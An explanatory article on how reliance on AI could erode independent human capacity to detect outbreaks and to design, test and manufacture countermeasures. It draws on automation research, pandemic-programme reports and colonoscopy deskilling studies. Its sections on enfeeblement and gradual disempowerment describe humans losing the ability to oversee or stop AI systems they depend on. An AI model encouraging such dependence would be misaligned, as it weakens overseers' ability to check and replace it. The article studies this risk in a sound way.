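# Loss of Independent Human Capacity for Pandemic Response under AI Dependence

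## What is an independent capacity for pandemic response, and how could AI remove it?

A pandemic response is the work that runs from the first report of an unusual illness to the vaccines, drugs and protective measures that control the disease. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of this work, from designing parts of vaccines to screening news for signs of an outbreak. An independent capacity for pandemic response means the people, skills, laboratories, factories and procedures that could run a response without AI, at a stated speed and scale. Automation researchers have argued since the 1980s that people who hand a task to a machine gradually lose the ability to do it and to supervise the machine. If that holds for pandemic response, societies could come to rely on AI and have little capacity to respond without it. No study has measured the whole effect in pandemic response,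 and much of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and industry.

### From first signal to delivered doses

A response starts with epidemic intelligence, which means finding, verifying and interpreting early signs of an outbreak. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) describes its routine in *Epidemic intelligence activities*. Every weekday, specialist scientists search a World Health Organization (WHO) platform that collects thousands of articles a day and automatically translates and sorts them. They also scan about 50 other sources.

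*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what happens next. An analyst at WHO headquarters finds a news article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The analyst suspects cholera, but cholera is rare in that province and an unusually high share of the patients are dying. After talking to cholera specialists, the analyst passes the signal to the WHO's office in the country, which confirms it with the health ministry the next day. A deeper risk assessment takes another two or three days. This kind of detection needs little equipment beyond computers but a lot of judgment. Hamblion and colleagues list 12 roles, all of which require training and experience in public health and epidemiology.

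Laboratories then identify the pathogen. They need patient samples, diagnostic tests, sequencing machines and staff who can interpret the results. This can take a while. UKHSA points out that COVID-19, Ebola in West Africa and Zika in the Americas were all first noticed as undiagnosed illness or death. Meanwhile, epidemiologists work out how the disease spreads, how often it kills and who is most at risk. Vaccine developers need those answers to decide whom to enrol in trials.

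The next step is to design a countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, published a target timetable for vaccines in *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). The timetable allows about 30 days for designing the vaccine and making the first batches, 60 for testing and 10 for seeking emergency approval. The fastest COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the release of the viral sequence to its first authorisation.

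Designing a vaccine can take very little of those 100 days. CEPI thinks scientists could conceivably design a new vaccine in two days if they already have a prototype for the pathogen. With a less familiar virus, immunologists and virologists may struggle to find the right part of it to target, and CEPI cites HIV as a sign that vaccines may not work against every future pandemic pathogen. So the loss of human design skill would matter most when the pathogen is unfamiliar.

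Testing requires volunteers, trial sites, laboratories that can measure immune responses, and regulators. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office's review of the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, describes the usual sequence. Phase 1 trials test basic safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy people. Phase 2 trials look for effectiveness and common side effects in dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 trials enrol hundreds to thousands. Companies in the programme overlapped some of these steps, but all collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting large trials.

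Making vaccines requires specialised plants, raw materials and people who know the process. The American programme ran short of all three. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week. Officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to work in quality control at two sites until the manufacturers could hire their own staff. GAO reported a shortage of facilities to make the sterile vials and syringes that hold the finished vaccine. Distributing the vaccine requires refrigerated storage, transport and staff to give the injections.

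Until drugs or vaccines are widely available, a response depends on non-pharmaceutical measures such as respirators, clean air, isolation and contact tracing. These require stockpiles, ventilation equipment, trained contact tracers and a public willing to cooperate.

### The switched-off test

A team has an independent capacity for one of these steps if it could do the task to the standard and in the time required with the AI switched off.

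The time limit is an important part of the test, and a team that would eventually succeed can still fail by missing it. CEPI's *What will it take?* compares two timelines for COVID-19. A vaccine delivered 100 days after the release of the viral sequence would have been available in April 2020, when the world had counted just over 2 million cases. The actual vaccine arrived in December, when the count was almost 70 million.

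The choice of time limit affects what a test of independent capacity detects. Suppose a team can develop a vaccine in 300 days, and AI cuts this to 100. If the AI becomes unavailable, the team may still need 300 days, or years of relying on the AI may have left it needing 500. The team would fail a 100-day test in both cases, but it has lost an ability only if it now needs 500 days. A team that still needs 300 can also be in trouble if planners counted on 100 days and ran down the stocks of masks that would have covered the gap. AI dependence, the state in which people can no longer do a task acceptably or in time without an AI system, covers both cases. The distinction matters because more practice would help the slower team and do much less for the faster one.

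The consequences also depend on what is switched off. The WHO platform for detecting outbreaks uses language-processing software to translate and filter articles. Without that software, analysts would need enough colleagues who read the relevant languages, or they would have to cover fewer articles.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a proposal for how diagnostic software should interact with doctors, sets a similar goal for medicine, "capability retained when AI is absent". A doctor's unaided performance is fairly easy to observe because patients come in every day, but pandemics are rare, so a health agency would have to stage an exercise. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress towards the 100-day goal, reports in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) that the goal is still out of reach in many areas and that systems for rapid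 activation "remain under-tested". A team that failed the switched-off test today might therefore have failed it before AI too, and only a comparison over time could show that AI was responsible.

### Checking and taking over

The worry about lost capacity is that people without independent expertise couldn't check the defences that AI builds for them, and couldn't respond by themselves if the AI were gone or they no longer trusted it.

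People may be able to check a defence against a pandemic without being able to produce one, or the reverse. Africa imported 99% of its vaccines until 2021, according to CEPI. Yet nine African regulators now have the WHO's "maturity level 3" rating, which marks a stable and well-functioning regulator, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. A good regulator can judge the trial results of a vaccine that no factory in its country could make.

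The opposite happens in contract manufacturing. Vaccine companies transfer the details of their production process to other sites, which GAO describes as a complex step that is especially difficult for new technologies such as mRNA. Afterward, staff at those sites can produce a vaccine they did not help design. They could keep making an AI-designed vaccine long after losing access to the AI, without knowing whether the design had a hidden flaw.

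The two abilities support each other, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes the argument that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to stop an AI system and still find it very hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. A health agency in this position might detect a fault in its AI and keep using it anyway. An agency with a good fallback but no ability to check its AI would not know when to use the fallback.

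This division of labour goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It points out that automation leaves a human operator with two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong, and argues that automation makes both harder.

Her argument about taking over starts with skills, which fade without use. An operator who was once experienced may no longer be after years of watching a machine. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also only really learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators must also keep track of the plant's current state. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to learn it, but someone who has to step in suddenly starts without that knowledge. And operators usually have to take over when something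 unusual is happening, which is when they need more skill than normal.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can monitor a source of information on which little happens for only about half an hour. She saw a deeper problem in asking an operator to judge whether an automatic system's decisions are right when engineers installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. If the system also works faster and weighs more factors, the operator can't check it in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

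The point about practice probably applies even more strongly to pandemics, because a control-room operator sees minor faults all the time, while a pandemic team may wait years for a real emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need a human to step in. The point about real-time checking applies less well, because regulators have weeks or months to examine a vaccine and can test it on people without following the reasoning behind its design. Bainbridge also noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A vaccine programme gives them more time than a cockpit does, although every week of delay means more deaths.

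### Four routes to loss

A capacity can disappear in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper on when people should defer to AI, warns that a specialist who always defers may become a "passive conduit" and lose the skill to challenge the system. It responds that experts who treat the AI's answer as strong evidence, but keep looking for reasons to overrule it, continue to exercise their judgment. This is plausible, but it depends on busy experts actually looking for those reasons.

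Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because AI did the work they would have learned from. The term comes from medical education, and *AI In Dental Education* applies it to students whose software does too much of the reasoning for them. Never-skilling is harder to notice than deskilling because nobody's performance gets worse. It's also harder to reverse, because newcomers need someone to teach them the whole skill, while lapsed experts can refresh what they once knew. Bainbridge raised the same worry in 1983 about automated plants, where the supervisors were former manual operators with skills their successors would never have. A pandemic team could pass the switched-off test for a decade because its older members still have the skills, then fail it soon after they retire.

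Institutions and factories can also decay. When a laboratory closes, a production line goes to other uses or a team breaks up, tacit knowledge is lost with it. This is the practical know-how that people pick up by doing and watching, and written instructions don't capture it. Turning off the AI doesn't bring any of this back. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the resulting shortage of skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human decisions. Because capacity can decay in this way, CEPI wants a network of "warm" factories that could switch to a new vaccine within days or weeks, with funding for experienced staff as well as equipment. Decay can also happen without AI. The American government recently closed several programmes for developing vaccines and antiviral drugs amid wider budget cuts, so anyone blaming AI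 for a lost laboratory has to rule out ordinary causes first.

The remaining route is reliance on one supplier. People may be as skilled as ever, but they have built their procedures around an AI system that somebody else controls. In June 2026, users outside the United States lost access to the most capable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on AI, treats this as a warning. It advises states that can't build such models to secure access to what they can get and to keep a fallback they can run themselves. That fallback could be a weaker AI model on a government's own computers. This would protect against a supplier cutting off access, but it would not count as an independent capacity, because the people using it might still be unable to respond to a pandemic without AI.

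### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

Bainbridge wrote about individual operators. More recent writers on AI risk have extended the idea to whole societies.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a process called enfeeblement, in which companies replace workers with AI because their competitors do. As problems become faster and more complicated, people hand over more decisions out of convenience, and using still more AI may be the only practical way to manage the added complexity. People then have little reason to learn difficult skills, and humanity eventually loses the know-how to run its own civilisation. This could happen without an AI rebelling. The scenario concerns society in general, and the paper gives no measurements to support it. The paper discusses pandemics separately, under bioterrorism, as something AI could help people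 cause.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is more about human influence than skill. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and cooperation. As AI replaces people, this need weakens, and institutions may drift away from what people want even if no AI system seeks power. The paper doesn't focus on pandemics, but its most useful idea for pandemic response is "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in human ability to do it, so skills can start to decline before AI is good enough to replace them. For example, a student who avoids vaccine manufacturing because they expect AI to take over the work contributes to a shortage of vaccine makers, even if that prediction is wrong.

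*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. This is a fair objection to a story in which humans slowly lose control of everything. It has less force against the worry about pandemic response, where an interruption is the dangerous case. A society with no human vaccine designers might get through an outbreak perfectly well if its AI kept working and stayed trustworthy. If the AI became unavailable during the outbreak, the society would have no one to design a vaccine.

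## Which parts of pandemic response does AI now do?

How much harm an interruption would do depends on what AI does in a response today, which varies widely by task. Sometimes AI only advises, flagging a news article or suggesting a protein to study, and a person does the rest. In other cases AI does the work and a person reviews it, as when a language model drafts an outbreak report and an editor corrects it. In a few places AI controls a process, choosing and carrying out steps without anyone approving each one.

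These roles leave people with different amounts of practice. Someone who takes advice from AI still does the task. Someone who reviews AI's work practices checking it, but may stop doing that work themselves. Staff who watch a process that AI controls may get little practice at doing or checking the work.

| Function | What AI does | Who decides | Is the non-AI method still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
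| Finding outbreaks | Translates and sorts articles, drafts some reports | Analysts and editors | Yes. Most of this work in Europe was manual in 2021 |
| Investigating and modelling | Writes and fixes code, summarises research, builds some models | Epidemiologists | Yes. A third of trainees in a 2024 survey used no AI |
| Identifying pathogens | Helps compare and classify genetic sequences | Laboratory scientists | Yes. Scientists still collect and test samples |
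| Designing countermeasures | Suggests vaccine targets, drug candidates and changes to proteins | Researchers | Partly. Laboratory and clinical tests continue, but how much design happens without AI is unclear |
| Running experiments | Chooses successive experiments in a few demonstrations | AI, within limits that people set | Yes |
| Manufacturing | Can take on narrow judgments, such as spotting defects | The manufacturer, under regulators' rules | EU rules from 2011 require a fallback for critical systems |
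| Non-pharmaceutical measures | Helps with planning and product development | Health officials and engineers | Yes |

### Finding and investigating outbreaks

European agencies did most of their epidemic intelligence by hand in 2021, according to *Epidemic intelligence activities among national public and animal health agencies*, a survey that called for more automation. For *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems*, Vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues (2026) collected data from 21 European countries between April 2023 and January 2024. Seven had an established software system to search case reports for unusual increases, four were planning one and ten had joined a pilot project.

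Those numbers show that automation was far from universal. They don't show how many countries used AI, because software can detect an unusual increase with ordinary statistics. All 21 countries had the daily reporting and at least three years of past data that automated detection needs, but 15 named limited funding as an obstacle. More countries may have adopted it since then.

Language models can do a different part of the job, extracting facts from written reports. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, has been developing tools for this. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes how its researchers used several language models together to extract information from the WHO's Disease Outbreak News, which reports on outbreaks around the world. The resulting database links diseases to places, dates and case counts, so an analyst can search it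 without reading every report.

The JRC's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, published in July 2026, extends this work to Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, the WHO platform that UKHSA's analysts search every weekday. The researchers compared preparing a model for the job by putting instructions and examples in the prompt with training it further on suitable data. They found that combining several models made the results more reliable, but warned that language models produce false information and are slow to incorporate new knowledge. That slowness is a problem in a new outbreak, when much of the important information is only days old. The tools are working prototypes that would need more development before routine use.

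In August, the JRC reported exploratory research showing that AI can help gather scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026). The JRC considers human oversight essential before agencies use such tools in real surveillance. The research is evidence that AI can help with this task, but not that European agencies have come to rely on it.

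*Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how BEACON, an outbreak-reporting network based at Boston University, divides work among several AI agents, which are language models with separate instructions. The agents extract the key facts, assess whether the source is credible, judge how severe and urgent the event is, and draft a report. Editors then review and expand each draft before publication.

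BEACON's agents therefore do some of the work that trains an analyst's judgment. The WHO analyst who suspected cholera had to spot what was unusual about the outbreak. An editor who receives a finished assessment can still do that, but has less need to. How much skill BEACON's editors keep probably depends on how often they check the original sources and whether they ever write a report from scratch.

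Public health agencies are still deciding how much to use AI. *Strengthening public health intelligence through data analytics and artificial intelligence* describes a May 2026 meeting where the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) explored how AI could help detect health threats earlier. In November, ECDC and Italy's national health institute trained 40 epidemiologists and technical experts to prepare for Epi+, a multilingual platform for detecting and assessing health threats. Nine pilot countries will start using it in 2027, according to ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026).

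Once an outbreak is confirmed, epidemiologists need to estimate how it will spread. *EpidemIQs* (2025) presents a team of AI agents that takes a research question, models an epidemic spreading through a network of contacts, runs the simulations and writes a paper. The agents finish in under half an hour, while a human expert would need an estimated 38 hours or more. Their developers tested the system on five epidemic scenarios and concluded that it still makes mistakes and shouldn't replace human authors. As a proof of concept, it shows that AI can do this kind of modelling from start to finish, but not that health agencies have handed the work over.

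AI has a more established role in gathering the evidence that goes into such models. The Public Health Agency of Canada leads a project with the WHO that uses AI under human oversight to speed up systematic reviews, which collect and compare all the studies on a question. *Fostering cross-community collaboration to advance pandemic and epidemic intelligence* describes how these reviews supply a shared collection of basic figures, such as incubation periods and the number of people each patient infects. An error in this collection could spread widely, because many modelling teams may use it.

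The best evidence on how outbreak investigators use AI comes from a survey of trainees. Smith, Girin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action*, invited all 220 fellows in the Canadian, American and European field epidemiology programmes to take part in late 2024. Fellows in these two-year programmes spend about three quarters of their time working in public health agencies under experienced supervisors. Of the 105 who replied, 69 (66%) used AI for work. The share was much higher in Europe (32 of 36) than in the United States (30 of 56) or Canada (7 of 13).

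The 69 respondents who used AI mostly used it for programming. Of these, 63 asked it to find errors in code, 52 to write code, 19 to suggest methods of analysis, and only 4 to suggest research questions. So most gave AI a technical step but still chose the question, and often the method, themselves. Half of the users said they were only "somewhat comfortable" with AI, and only 21 of the 105 respondents had received any training in it.

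Some fellows worried about relying too much on AI while they were still learning, but others said it helped them learn new coding techniques. Smith and colleagues, who help run the programmes, see a tension between teaching the principles of epidemiology and letting fellows rely on AI. ECDC's *Annex 17. Do's and Don'ts*, its working guidance for European fellows, calls for clear boundaries on generative AI in a programme based on "learning by doing".

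More than half of the fellows didn't reply to the survey, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is also two years old, and AI models have improved greatly since. Its most important limit is that it recorded what fellows used, but not what they could do without AI. A fellow who asks ChatGPT to fix an error to save ten minutes would give the same answer as one who couldn't finish the analysis alone.

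Laboratories also use AI to identify pathogens, mainly by analysing genetic sequences. Figures on AI in diagnosis can make this seem more common than it is. Nearly three quarters of EU countries report using AI-assisted diagnostics, according to EP PerMed's *WHO Report on AI in Health Care across EU Member States*, but that figure covers health care in general, including tools that read medical images, so it is weak evidence of AI use in the laboratories that would identify a new virus.

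### Designing countermeasures

AI companies have moved into pandemic defence, most visibly in vaccine and drug design. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026. A month later it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which sponsors vetted developers to build defensive tools with the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists uses such as summarising research, helping to design laboratory protocols, modelling epidemics and supporting decisions. OpenAI also opened the model to selected American and allied government partners. It calls this "trusted access", in which a company gives vetted users restricted capabilities that it can later withdraw.

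The first partners in OpenAI's programme are at an early stage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs countermeasures using AI, supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests, is examining whether OpenAI's tools can help its scientists interpret data and pick stronger candidates. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to add GPT-Rosalind to its protein-engineering system to speed up the screening of altered enzymes. CEPI has access for its work on developing vaccines faster, including for the Ebola outbreak that was under way when the programme was announced.

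In all three cases, AI would help scientists choose what to test. Livermore's staff would still run experiments on the candidates, and a vaccine from CEPI's partners would still need clinical trials. This testing would usually catch a bad suggestion before it hurt anyone, though time would be wasted. Independent capacity could still decline slowly, because researchers who stop choosing candidates themselves may get worse at it, even if they can still test what the AI proposes.

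OpenAI's published aims partly address this. Its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, states that its early-warning work "should strengthen existing surveillance and response institutions, not displace them". The plan calls for experts to review what OpenAI's models produce, and proposes exercises to find out where AI improves planning and where human review remains essential.

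However, a surveillance agency might keep its budget and all its staff while they gradually lose the ability to work without the model. OpenAI's exercises could detect this if some teams took part with the AI switched off, but the plan doesn't include such a comparison. It proposes measuring whether AI makes institutions readier, not how ready they would be without it.

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, announced a joint programme in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. The company gives trusted researchers access to its latest systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. Isomorphic has set up a unit that would use its drug design engine for governments and non-profit organisations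 during a new outbreak.

The programme includes two kinds of help that would leave users in very different positions if the AI disappeared. One is AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms. Google DeepMind is using it to improve the software that analyses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample to identify the organisms present. Laboratories can run the faster algorithms it finds as ordinary software. They could therefore continue sequencing without AlphaEvolve, though further improvements would stop and staff might struggle to repair code that nobody on the team wrote.

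Isomorphic's drug design engine is different because people need it each time they want a new design. If a government planned its response around the unit and the engine became unavailable, the government would have to find other designers. The harm would depend on whether chemists elsewhere could still do the job in time, which they might not if they had moved to other work because everyone expected Isomorphic to do it.

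Thomsen and Hatchett (2026), the heads of the Novo Nordisk Foundation and CEPI, describe two global platforms that would use AI to combine information for infectious disease research and response. The World Economic Forum is supporting the platforms' development. Like the OpenAI and Google DeepMind announcements, their account is better evidence of plans than of results. Neither company's announcement names a vaccine or drug from its programme that has reached patients.

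### Laboratories and factories

AI has come closest to controlling a process in automated laboratories, where a model chooses experiments and robots carry them out. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment to create Coscientist. The system planned and ran well-known chemical reactions, although people had to move the sample plates by hand.

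OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger demonstration in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. The model designed a round of experiments, robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. After testing about 36,000 reaction mixtures, it had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%.

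In laboratories like these, people choose the goal and maintain the equipment, but no longer decide what to try next. Learning to make that decision is a large part of a young scientist's laboratory training. Little of this skill is lost while such laboratories are rare and most scientists still plan their own experiments. The two demonstrations show that AI can direct experiments, but neither produced a countermeasure, so they aren't evidence that pandemic response already relies on AI to do this.

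Vaccine factories have used automation for decades, and much of it isn't AI. Control software can keep a tank at the right temperature by following rules that engineers wrote. A factory uses AI when a model trained on data takes over a judgment, such as whether a filled vial has a defect. The new programmes from AI companies largely leave out manufacturing. OpenAI's action plan, for example, lists manufacturing and delivery among the things governments should strengthen.

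In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would limit how medicine manufacturers use AI. The annex would be added to the Commission's mandatory rules on good manufacturing practice. It covers AI models used in critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Public consultation on the draft closed in October 2025.

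Under the draft, a model used for a critical task must be static, meaning it doesn't keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. This excludes generative AI, including large language models, from these tasks. A manufacturer could use a fixed image-recognition model to inspect vials, but couldn't let a chatbot decide whether a batch was safe to release. Generative AI could help with less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for the results.

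Two other provisions concern human skill. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well the old process worked. If a manufacturer tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, it must monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual task. This monitoring would give regulators a record of whether human checkers were getting worse, the kind of record that is missing for epidemiologists.

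The draft doesn't address whether a plant could run without its AI. The 2011 version of Annex 11 addresses this for computer systems in general. It requires manufacturers to arrange for critical processes to continue if a system breaks down, for instance with a manual or alternative system, and to document and test those arrangements. This comes close to legally requiring the switched-off test. But the fallback can be another computer system, so a manufacturer could comply without keeping anyone who can do the job by hand.

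### From use to dependence

Many virologists would object that AI is nowhere near replacing them. Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues argue this in *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, a commentary the American Society for Virology published on its website. They credit AI with successes in analysing viral genomes, predicting protein structures and forecasting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would become dominant. But they think claims about predicting new outbreaks go beyond the evidence, because whether a virus emerges depends on ecology, animals and human behaviour, which are hard to capture in data.

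Their strongest argument is that better AI models can't make up for missing data. Models learn from viruses that people have already found and sequenced, and most viruses are still unknown. Some countries sequence very little, and laboratories collect wastewater samples in such different ways that a model can register a change of method as a change in the disease. If this is right, field and laboratory skills, like design skills, will matter most when a pathogen is unfamiliar.

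Traverse and colleagues also predict that AI won't replace biological judgment "in the next decades". They offer little support for such a long forecast, and AI is improving quickly. Even if they are right and virologists are still needed, never-skilling could reduce the number of new experts.

So far, the evidence shows widespread use of AI but not widespread dependence. None of the studies of surveillance or field epidemiology tested how well people worked after the AI was taken away. Many of the systems are prototypes, and agencies still have staff who did the same work without AI a few years ago.

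Analysts seem most likely to depend on AI when screening news for outbreaks, because there is too much for people to read it all. Without software to translate and sort the news, they would probably still find many outbreaks through doctors, laboratories and other sources, but they might find some of them later.

Training programmes for field epidemiologists could test fairly cheaply whether their fellows can still analyse an outbreak without AI. They could give fellows a set of case records and a time limit, and repeat the test each year to see whether new fellows were getting worse. Supervisors trained before ChatGPT could take the same test for comparison, though this will become harder as they retire.

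## Do experts lose skill when they work with AI?

The studies that come closest to testing whether experts lose skill after working with AI are in medicine, mainly colonoscopy. One found that experienced doctors working without AI detected fewer growths after their clinics introduced it than before, but two others found no decline. Experiments with students, programmers and online volunteers give clearer evidence of a different problem, that people who let AI do a task often learn less from it. None of these studies tested people who work on pandemics.

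### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI systems in these studies analyse the live video and mark suspected growths on the screen.

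Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. As part of a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

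Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. This fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it probably wasn't due to chance alone. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

This still doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse. The study didn't follow similar doctors who never got AI over the same months, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the decline.

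Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. With more patients to see, some doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when doctors search for growths. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so they couldn't fully check whether the two groups were alike. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, considers the missing times important and thinks differences between the patients probably affected the result even after the adjustments.

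The procedures with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that working with AI had lowered the doctors' own performance. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI.

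Other results also make a large loss of skill less likely. Doctors found almost as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review of how AI affects human abilities, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

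Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than before, so they were still getting regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it's off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Inattention harms patients as much as a lack of skill does, but it should be easier to fix.

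### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or larger.

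The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the period before AI use and the period after it.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI might worsen unaided performance only temporarily. The two studies also measured different things. Doctors in Norway could have missed more of the smallest polyps without changing that study's result. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

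But the study included only thirteen doctors, and some of the less experienced ones did fewer than 30 procedures in the last period. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A large loss of skill is therefore unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. After matching similar patients, the study compared 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it. Doctors who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

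An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal". But doctors at the centre continued to do many procedures without AI, and a hospital that used it for every patient might get a different result. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. This improvement could hide a small loss of skill.

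By far the largest study didn't test unaided performance. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for American military veterans. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities randomly chosen to receive AI, and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities still waiting for it. This comparison group, which the Polish study lacked, lets the researchers separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed over those months.

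The researchers knew which facilities had AI but not which procedures doctors used it in, so they couldn't check whether doctors had become worse at unaided procedures. Dominitz and colleagues conclude that the effect on doctors' own skills "remains undetermined". In a survey of 124 doctors who had the AI devices, a quarter worried about relying on them too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The veterans' health system has since bought AI for all its facilities, so researchers there will no longer be able to compare doctors with and without access.

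### What people learn when AI helps them

Researchers can be more confident about what caused a difference when they decide at random who gets AI, as they can in an experiment. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

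The programmers who had used AI scored 17% lower on the quiz, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin think the others learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of behaviour. In the three patterns where people thought hard about the problem, for example by asking the AI to explain its code, average scores ranged from 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% in the other three. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

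Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints but not answers, or without AI. Their experiment covered nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school during four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

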